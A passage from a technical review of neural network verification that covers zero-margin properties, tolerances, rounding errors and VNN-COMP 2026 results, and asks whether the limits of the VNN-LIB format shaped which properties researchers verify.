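The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance. If the verifier only has to prove x·x > −10⁻⁶, it stops after 11 halvings. This guarantee is weaker, because x·x − 0.0000005 would also pass even though it is negative at x = 0. dReal never accepts a false property in this way, but it may return "δ-sat" for x·x ≥ 0, which leaves the user without a proof.

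A smaller tolerance takes little extra work if the expression touches zero at a single point. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ takes three more halvings. It takes far more work if the expression is zero along a line. An example is

(x₁ − x₂)·(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0, for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

For a square of side s on the diagonal, the bound is −s². Repeatedly halving both sides ends with 2,048 squares along the diagonal at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and 32,768 at 10⁻⁸.

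### Exact equalities

A property that requires two outputs to be equal has zero margin everywhere, because it consists of the inequalities f(x) − g(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) − f(x) ≥ 0, whose left sides are exactly 0 at every input. If f and g are both a single ReLU of x, and the verifier relaxes them separately on a box from l to u around 0, the best lower bound on their difference is l·u/(u − l). The same loss left the earlier monotonicity bound at −0.5. On [−1, 2] the bound is −2/3, and each halving of the input box only halves the bound. Splitting on the neurons or tracking the difference between the networks still gives exactly 0. Where neither is possible, users normally have to prove instead that the outputs differ by at most some ε.

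If a query contains an equality, a verifier may be unable to return an exact counterexample when the property is false. Suppose the query is to find an x in [1, 2] with x·x = 2. A solution exists, so no correct verifier can prove that there is none. But no floating-point number has a square of exactly 2, so a verifier that returns floating-point numbers can only give an approximate solution, and the user has to decide how much error to accept.

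### Conditions that vanish at an equilibrium

Lyapunov conditions have zero margin at the equilibrium, where V can't decrease any further, so Li and colleagues add a tolerance. Their simplified condition is V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε, where g(x) is again the next state. On its own, this condition allows V to rise by almost ε at every step, so with ε = 10⁻⁶, V could rise by almost 1 over a million steps.

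Their code example checks a stronger condition, with a required rate of decrease of 10%:

V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶

This forces V to shrink whenever it is above 10⁻⁵, and once V is at or below 10⁻⁵ it stays there. As long as the state never leaves the box, the system therefore gets arbitrarily close to the region where V is at most 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance from the target, this region has a radius of about 0.003. That may be good enough for a drone, but proving convergence to the target takes a separate argument for this region, usually based on a linear approximation of the system.

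The stability benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids the problem because its specifications cover only states where V lies between two numbers c₁ and c₂, which excludes the equilibrium when c₁ is above 0.

### When is branch and bound complete?

Whether branch and bound must eventually give an answer depends on what it splits and how it solves the pieces.

Splitting on the activations of a network's k ReLUs produces at most 2ᵏ cases. In each case, the network is linear and the inputs form a polytope, so a linear program can find the exact minimum or show that the case contains no inputs. The search therefore ends even if the margin is zero. This guarantee requires a piecewise linear network, linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and exact arithmetic. If the property contains an "or", the linear program must include the negations of all the disjuncts at once. A verifier that tests them one at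 a time can't prove "x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₂ ≥ x₁", even after splitting every ReLU. A verifier that finds its multipliers by gradient ascent generally only approaches the exact minimum, so with zero margin it may need a linear programming solver to finish.

Splitting the input box works for sines and products as well as ReLUs, provided the relaxations become exact as the boxes shrink. If the smallest value of the expression is positive, the bounds on small enough boxes are positive too, and the search ends. If the expression is negative somewhere, it is negative on a whole region, and test points will eventually land in it. The search may run forever only if the smallest value is exactly 0.

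| Procedure | Queries it covers | Zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting ReLUs, with an exact linear program for each case | piecewise linear | finishes |
| SMT solving with exact arithmetic | piecewise linear, any Boolean structure | finishes |
| Splitting inputs | any continuous functions with relaxations that become exact | may never finish |
| dReal | many nonlinear functions, bounded variables | finishes, but may answer "δ-sat" |

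None of these guarantees sets a practical limit on running time. CVC4 and Z3 would eventually have settled all of Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu queries, but solved none in four hours. Input splitting can take just as long. Suppose there are five inputs, each with a range of length 1, the error of the bound equals the width of the box, and the margin is 0.01. Splitting the inputs evenly then takes about 10 billion boxes. Real verifiers split unevenly and need far fewer, but the number of inputs still matters a lot. Agate, a new tool that splits inputs and uses simple interval bounds, proved 85 of the 139 true properties of ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. On SAT ReLU, which has up to 100 inputs, it proved one of 50.

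### Rounding errors

Verifiers compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every operation. A verifier that rounds each lower bound down to stay sound can't prove a property whose margin is smaller than the accumulated rounding error. One that ignores rounding may accept a false property. In the x·x example, the bound −2/4ᵏ becomes too small for single precision after about 76 halvings and rounds to 0, so this verifier would report a proof. That property is true, but the verifier would also accept x·x ≥ 10⁻⁵⁰, which is false at x = 0, because 10⁻⁵⁰ rounds to 0 too.

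Rounding can also make a property that was correctly proved over the real numbers fail in the deployed program. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). It increases monotonically over the reals, but in single precision it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

Verifying the code itself would avoid the discrepancy. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. So for now, most properties of whole networks can't be proved in practice if the proof has to account for every rounding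 step.

### Solve rates by type of property

The VNN-COMP 2026 results show how often verifiers proved or falsified each kind of property. The table covers α,β-CROWN, which won, and PyRAT, which came third and also entered every benchmark. Each entry gives the number of properties proved, falsified and left unsolved. "Unsolved" includes "unknown" answers, timeouts and crashes, because Ladner and colleagues don't separate them.

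| Benchmark | What must hold | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | the ten original properties, some with "or" | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| YOLO | at least one predicted box still finds the object | 66 / 0 / 6 | 50 / 0 / 22 |
| SAT ReLU | no input satisfies the encoded formula | 50 / 50 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 11 |
| LSNC-ReLU | a drone controller is stable within a ring | 68 / 12 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 72 |
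| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | a relation between two networks | 46 / 4 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 10 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | monotonicity | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | a nonlinear condition | 34 / 16 / 0 | 32 / 17 / 1 |
| ml4acopf | power-grid limits with sines and products | 62 / 6 / 1 | 34 / 6 / 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | local robustness | 127 / 33 / 40 | 88 / 31 / 81 |
| TinyImageNet | local robustness | 139 / 38 / 23 | 75 / 35 / 90 |
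| Vision transformers | local robustness | 123 / 0 / 77 | 70 / 0 / 130 |
| Certified training | local robustness | 27 / 11 / 22 | 6 / 10 / 44 |

α,β-CROWN left 25% of the problems in the last four rows unsolved, although local robustness is the easiest property to state. In the seven rows from YOLO to ml4acopf, which contain the disjunctive, relational and nonlinear properties, it left only 1.5% unsolved. This doesn't mean that complicated properties are easier to prove. The image networks are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks, and the benchmarks' authors removed images that were easy to verify. The monotonicity benchmark says nothing about proofs, because every property in it is false.

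The two ACAS Xu benchmarks with true properties allow a fairer comparison, since they use similar networks and time limits. For most tools, comparing two networks was harder than checking one. PyRAT solved all 186 of the original problems, which check one network, but only 40 of the 50 that compare two. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, solved all 186 and 38 of the 50, and CORA solved 184 and 32. Only α,β-CROWN solved every problem in both benchmarks.

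The choice of tool can matter more than the type of property. α,β-CROWN proved 68 stability properties in LSNC-ReLU and PyRAT proved none of them, so these are clear cases of true properties that a tool accepted but could not prove. When all tools fail on a property, nobody knows whether it is true. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, most of them in little more than a second. No other tool confirmed more than 123, but ACT's claims are hard to refute because the benchmark excludes images on which an attack succeeded.

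The cruise-control results contradict each other. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems and found 16 violations, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have reported proving at least one property that another tool reported as violated, yet none of the three received a penalty. Under the competition's rules, this can happen only if the counterexample misses the output constraints by at most 10⁻⁴. The property holds or fails by so little that the answer depends on how a tool rounds.

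## Did narrow input languages decide which properties get verified?

Much of the published work on neural network verification concerns local robustness. One explanation is that researchers verify what their tools accept. The common formats and parsers take a box of inputs and comparisons between outputs, which is all that robustness needs. Researchers who want to verify other properties have no way to submit them, so tool developers see no demand. If this is right, narrow input languages discouraged work on other properties as well as making some of them awkward to write.

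Alberti and colleagues argue that the field is still centred on robustness, partly because specification languages can't express properties that involve several networks. But they also write that VNN-LIB was designed for a community that already focused on local robustness. If so, the focus came before the format, although the format may have helped to sustain it. Shriver and colleagues likewise designed DNNV's property language to express whatever existing verifiers could check.

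Cordeiro and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers put algorithms first and treated language support as secondary or unimportant. They sort properties into three classes: geometric properties, which concern inputs near given data and include local robustness; hyperproperties, which must hold for any input, such as global robustness; and domain-specific properties, which depend on what the inputs mean, as in ACAS Xu. VNN-LIB 1.0 was a poor fit for both hyperproperties and robustness. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier. People verified robustness anyway, because a script can write the file, so inconvenience alone probably didn't steer them away from other properties.

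Both papers have authors who develop CAISAR or Vehicle, the richer languages that would solve the problem. This is a reason to check the argument against the benchmarks, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the benchmarks contain

Only two of the 19 benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues collected in 2021 contained properties whose input constraints weren't boxes. This fits the claim but is weak evidence for it, because most benchmarks at the time existed only in the format of the verifier they were introduced with. The collection therefore mainly shows what tool developers chose to test.

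Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026. Eleven of the 23 test robustness in a broad sense, meaning that a network must keep its answer when an image or a sentence changes slightly. Two more mix robustness with other properties, and the remaining ten test something else.

The eleven robustness benchmarks, however, contain 2,227 of the competition's 3,618 individual problems, or 62%. Excluding safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 1,080 problems, lowers the share to 45%.

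The table sorts the 23 benchmarks by the features this history covers. The middle column counts the problems as a verifier receives them, and the last column counts the questions the benchmarks' authors started from. The descriptions are short, so some entries are judgement calls.

| Feature | In the files | In the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Input set that isn't a box | 0 | 5 (distribution shift, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, MetaRoom, safeNLP) |
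| Requirement with an "or" | 4 | 4 (ACAS Xu, LSNC-ReLU, SAT ReLU, YOLO) |
| Several networks, or several runs of one | 0 | 6 (cersyve, cGAN, distribution shift, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, NN4Sys) |
| Nonlinear condition or system | 0 | 3 (cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf) |

In the files, all 23 benchmarks have boxes as input sets, one network per query and linear conditions on its outputs. At least 17 have a purely conjunctive requirement; the descriptions don't specify whether ReluSplitter and SoundnessBench do. The "or" is the only one of the four features that authors regularly write into the specification itself. It occurs in 389 problems, including 137 of the 186 for ACAS Xu.

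The last column looks different because authors moved the complications into the model file. NN4Sys, which covers networks used in databases and video streaming, includes monotonicity properties that compare two inputs. Its queries also exist in VNN-LIB 1.0, so both runs must be in a single model. In cersyve, the model file combines a safety certificate with the controller and the system's dynamics. The certificate must stay valid from one state to the next, so this is also essentially a relational property. The power-grid formulas of ml4acopf are part of its network, as described earlier. The cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to the car in the generated image.

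### Exact encodings and looser ones

LinearizeNN and ml4acopf changed their networks because of VNN-LIB's limits. Both encodings are exact, and verifiers have since proved most of the properties, so the format made extra work for the authors but didn't prevent the verification.

MetaRoom tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The movement is a single number, such as a distance along one axis, so the possible images form a curve. The benchmark drops this constraint and gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own interval, which also admits countless images that no camera movement produces. An earlier paper that shares some authors with MetaRoom kept the single number. The images come from projecting a dense cloud of 3D points, which is hard to write as network layers, so the format may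 not be the only reason the benchmark dropped it.

The distribution-shift benchmark avoids this loss. It tests a digit classifier on slanted digits produced by a trained generator placed in front of the classifier. The box then applies to the generator's inputs, so the set of slanted images doesn't have to be a box. The result still depends on how well the generator imitates real slanting.

LSNC-ReLU replaces the physics of a drone with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it, so that verifiers don't need to handle trigonometric functions. A proof therefore covers the approximation, not the drone. A richer specification language wouldn't have removed the need for this substitution, which was made because the verifiers supported a limited range of operations.

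The networks in two other benchmarks were also changed to suit the verifiers. The learned database indexes behind NN4Sys use one network to choose which of several others to run. Few verifiers could handle that switch, so NN4Sys uses one large network instead. TLL Verify Bench rearranges networks with several parallel paths into ordinary stacked layers, because many tools accept only that form.

These cases suggest that people who want an unusual property can usually get it into the competition in some form. But the cases include only people who succeeded, and the benchmarks would not show whether anyone read the format description, saw no way to state a property and gave up.

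### Some inputs have meanings and others don't

Alberti and colleagues also offer a competing explanation. Modern networks often take images or text as input, and it is often impractical or even impossible to write down what a network should do with such inputs, but robustness is still well defined.

The 2026 benchmarks fit this explanation well. Of the eleven robustness benchmarks, ten involve images, and nobody can write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as intervals for pixels. The eleventh, safeNLP, has only 30 inputs, but they are coordinates of an encoded sentence, and no single coordinate means anything to a person. Of the ten benchmarks that test something else, three are synthetic. The other seven have at most 402 inputs each, and many of these inputs are quantities such as distances, angles and electrical loads, so an engineer can write a condition like "the intruder is straight ahead"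 as an interval for an angle.

Both groups use the same format, so it can't explain why they differ. Small inputs also make verification easier, which could account for some of the pattern. The Collins benchmark of aircraft maintenance networks is a mixed case. Its networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but these are sensor readings over time, and the benchmark's properties include monotonicity and requirements that given readings lead to a given remaining lifetime, as well as robustness.

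Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which is that a specification should cover only inputs the network will actually receive, but usually no one has a mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. As a result, someone who starts with a more ambitious property may still end up with one that resembles local robustness.

Dankworth and Schwalbe add that the concepts in a rule such as "red and octagonal means stop sign" may not be known when the network is trained. A more expressive format wouldn't supply those concepts.

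### Cost, competition and scale

Robustness is also easy to specify. Given a trained classifier and a test set, a script can produce a property for every image. safeNLP has 1,054 different specifications, most of them presumably generated automatically. The ten ACAS Xu specifications, which the competition still uses, came from people who understood the collision-avoidance system. This is a good reason not to read too much into the 62% figure, since the number of problems is a poor measure of how much anyone cared about them.

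Competitions may reinforce the preference. Tool teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track of VNN-COMP, so a property that few tools support is likely to end up in the extended track, as the four benchmarks that require VNN-LIB 2.0 did. Developers of competing tools also proposed or helped propose 13 of the 23 benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team did so for seven of these.

The effect of the vote seems limited, though. The extended track is scored too, and every proposed benchmark received at least one vote. Benchmarks can also move from the extended track to the regular one. An overview in the 2026 report lists ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU and YOLO as extended, but all three were in the regular track in 2026. The overview apparently dates from the year before, since it has the same split of 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. Tool developers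 also propose properties other than robustness. The α,β-CROWN team's seven proposals include stability, monotonicity and YOLO's disjunctive requirement.

Verifying larger networks was also an obvious priority, and keeping the property simple and familiar helps because only the network changes. About eight of the 23 benchmarks exist mainly to test the verifiers. VGGNet16 tests them on a network with 138 million parameters, the CORA benchmark rewards speed, ReluSplitter creates harder problems from old ones, and SAT ReLU is used to look for bugs. A researcher with this aim might well choose robustness even if the format allowed any property.

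VNN-COMP also doesn't cover the whole field. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate ARCH-COMP category for systems in which a network repeatedly acts on its surroundings and receives new measurements. They describe VNN-COMP as focusing on the network by itself. Some of the richer properties that seem missing from its benchmarks may have been submitted elsewhere.

### What evidence would separate these explanations?

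The most direct test is to extend a format and see whether new kinds of property appear. VNN-LIB 2.0 is one such extension. The call for the 2026 competition went out ten weeks after its release, and the four benchmarks that need the new version were ready by the summer. They make up about 6% of the competition's problems, and judging by their names, three are relational or nonlinear.

This modestly supports the claim that the old format had kept some properties from being verified. Two of the four reuse the ACAS Xu networks, so they could be demonstrations of the new format rather than requests from people with a system to check. In two of the four, every property was false, which would be odd for requirements that an engineer expected a finished system to meet. Monotonicity had also appeared in the competition before, inside merged model files. The comparison of two ACAS Xu networks is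 a better candidate for a new type of property, since none of the 23 described benchmarks compares the outputs of two networks.

If the format was the main obstacle, relational and nonlinear properties should become more common for image networks as well as for controllers. If the main obstacle is specifying what an image network should do, these properties should appear mostly where inputs have physical meanings. So far, three of the four new benchmarks concern aircraft or cruise control, which favours the second explanation, but four benchmarks are too few to settle it. A longer series would be more informative, especially if image benchmarks were counted separately.

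Marabou, which has a permissive interface, provides a second comparison. Its users have checked navigation loops, scheduling fairness and hidden activation patterns, a much more varied list than local robustness. But people with such properties would naturally choose a tool that accepts them, so the list doesn't show that anyone thought of these properties because of the interface. To find that out, one would have to follow the same research groups before and after they got access to a richer language, or ask benchmark authors which properties they had dropped and why. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study. Alberti and colleagues mention that CAISAR has had industrial users, whose specifications would be useful evidence, but those cases aren't public.
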